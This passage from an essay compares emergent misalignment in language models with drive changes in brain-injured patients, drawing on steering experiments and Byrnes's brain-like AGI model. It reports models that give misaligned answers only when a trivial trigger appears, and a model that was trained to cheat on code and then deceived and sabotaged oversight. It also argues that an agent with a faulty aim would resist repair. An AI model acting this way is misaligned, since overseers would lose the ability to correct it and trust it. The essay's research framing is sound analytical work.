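Keeping the size of the intervention constant gives a better test of whether position matters. The researchers took the persona pattern from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added random patterns of the same size. The effect is modest, but the only difference was which pattern they added. Doctors saw roughly the same thing when they started and stopped mania by switching contacts on the same electrode.

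Changing a pattern can have opposite effects depending on when researchers intervene. Lowering the persona pattern in a finished model usually reduces misbehavior. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from it during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent. Perhaps training compensated for the steering, and this compensation persisted after the steering stopped.

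### Faults in a brain-like learner

Language models learn mainly from text, so they are a poor stand-in for an animal that gets hungry. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, has proposed a model of the brain that may be more useful here. He also uses it to predict how AI systems built on the same plan would behave.

*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post in the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part (unrelated to steering a language model). The learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. Its output is useless early in life and improves with experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its wiring, and it sends the rewards that train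 the learning part.

On this view, people have innate drives, such as hunger and an interest in other people's approval, and acquire explicit goals, such as getting out of debt. The steering part contains no concept of debt, so nobody is born with that goal. It forms when the learning part connects the idea of debt with things the innate drives already reward or punish. Byrnes concludes that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering part.

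If he is right, damage to the cortex can change how existing drives attach to things in the world, but it can't create a new innate drive. Nobody could ever acquire an innate drive for slot machines or Johnny Cash. Damage to the hypothalamus, however, might alter a drive directly. This is consistent with Sartori and colleagues' theory that pressure on the hypothalamus redirected the pediatrician's sexual interest, but it isn't new evidence for it.

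The predictions below about different faults are inferences from a simplified version of the model, and no one has tested them on a working system of this kind. Suppose an agent has a learned value, *V*, for each activity. It takes up an activity regularly when *V* is above 0.5, and occasionally tries others out of curiosity. After each try, that activity's *V* moves a tenth of the way toward the reward received.

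The first kind of change is a fault in the reward signal that adds 0.6 to the reward for an activity really worth 0.2. The agent's estimate of the activity's value, *V*, doesn't change until the agent tries it. *V* then climbs toward 0.8 and passes 0.5 on the seventh try, when the agent begins to pursue the activity regularly. New wants should therefore develop gradually and grow out of things the agent already does now and then. They should also outlast the fault. If *V* has reached 0.8 by the time someone repairs the signal, it takes another seven tries to bring it back below 0.5. Dopamine agonists seem to act somewhat like this, and a gambler's inflated estimate of a bet would fade in the same way.

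If a fault in the learned values raises an activity's *V* from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent could start pursuing it immediately, whatever its history. Because the reward signal still works, seven disappointing tries correct the error. But if the fault lowers a good activity's *V* from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent stops doing it and may take a very long time to correct the error. Losses of interest should therefore last longer than new interests. This would be hard to check from published cases, because doctors are more likely to write about new interests, such as gambling, than lost ones, such as gardening.

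In Byrnes's wider theory, the learning part proposes plans and the steering part keeps or discards them. A fault in this check would leave the agent's values unchanged but lower the threshold for acting on them, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent would then act on many weak and unrelated inclinations, as most of Joyal's patients seem to have done. Repairing the check should stop this, except where the fault has left behind a new desire. Suppose the agent had valued an activity at only 0.3 because it had hardly ever tried it, when its real worth was 0.9. After four tries, *V* rises just above 0.5, so the agent will continue even after the check is repaired.

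Mr. B.'s case doesn't fit the first kind of fault very well. If stimulation had trained him to value Johnny Cash, he should have kept playing the records for a while after the stimulator failed. Instead he ignored them, apparently without having to unlearn anything. Stimulation more likely changed how the music affected him while it was on.

The predictions also show why a temporary fault could become permanent in an agent that never stops learning. During the fault, the agent will have tried new things and adjusted its values, and it may have given up activities it would need to try again to correct those values. A language model with fixed weights, by contrast, returns to its previous behavior as soon as researchers stop steering it.

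Byrnes argues that a seemingly simple aim, such as increasing a bank balance, could lead a sufficiently capable AI to escape human control. An agent that acquired an aim through a fault would have a similar reason to avoid repair, since the repair might remove the aim. The factory supervisor who felt cheerful on stimulation is a mild human parallel, as he and his wife resisted any change to the settings.

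But continual learning also corrects many errors, as the seven disappointing tries show. The danger is greatest where the agent no longer receives accurate feedback, either because it avoids an activity or because it can influence its own rewards. Unlike surgeons, developers can restore a saved copy from before the fault, but they would have to notice the fault first, and they would lose anything useful the agent had learned since.

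### Why patients and models are hard to compare

Fine-tuning is a poor analogy for a tumor. A tumor presses on whatever is next to it, regardless of what behavior results. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make a model's answers more like the examples, and all 6,000 examples in Betley's study pushed the model in the same direction. To imitate a tumor, researchers would have to delete or scramble the weights in one region, which would probably make a model less coherent more often than malicious. Steering is a closer counterpart to electrodes, and changing the reward signal is a closer counterpart to dopamine drugs.

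Language models also learn from the writing of millions of people, and can imitate a saint in one sentence and a criminal in the next. A small change to a model may be enough to switch which character it imitates. Nobody has shown that people have a comparable set of complete characters to switch between. The patients mostly kept their memories, manners of speech and opinions while one or several of their appetites changed, so a shift from one persona to another isn't a good description of what happened to them.

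"Motive" may be too strong a word for the models. A desire normally affects what a person does in different situations and over time, even when acting on it has drawbacks for them. In Betley's main test, the fine-tuned model gave separate answers to eight questions, and about 80 percent of those answers were not misaligned. His team describes the misbehavior as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed".

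Misalignment can also depend on trivial features of a request. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes three models trained on harmful medical advice that always came with an instruction to put the reply between start and end tags. When test questions included the instruction, 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0 to 1 percent without it. In another version, one model misbehaved when the request told it to begin with a phrase about a duck. If a person advocated tyranny only when someone mentioned ducks, his doctors would hardly say that he wanted to be a tyrant.

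Containment was less complete with financial advice, where 6 to 16 percent of the answers were misaligned even without the instruction. But misaligned answers in more conversations still don't show that the model has a motive. To find one, researchers would have to give a model long tasks with real choices and see whether it kept working toward the same end when the wording changed and the task took more effort.

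A model's behavior in such tasks can differ from its answers to questions. Wang's team trained a model to cheat on programming problems, and afterwards found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight. The same model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions about wishes and opinions.
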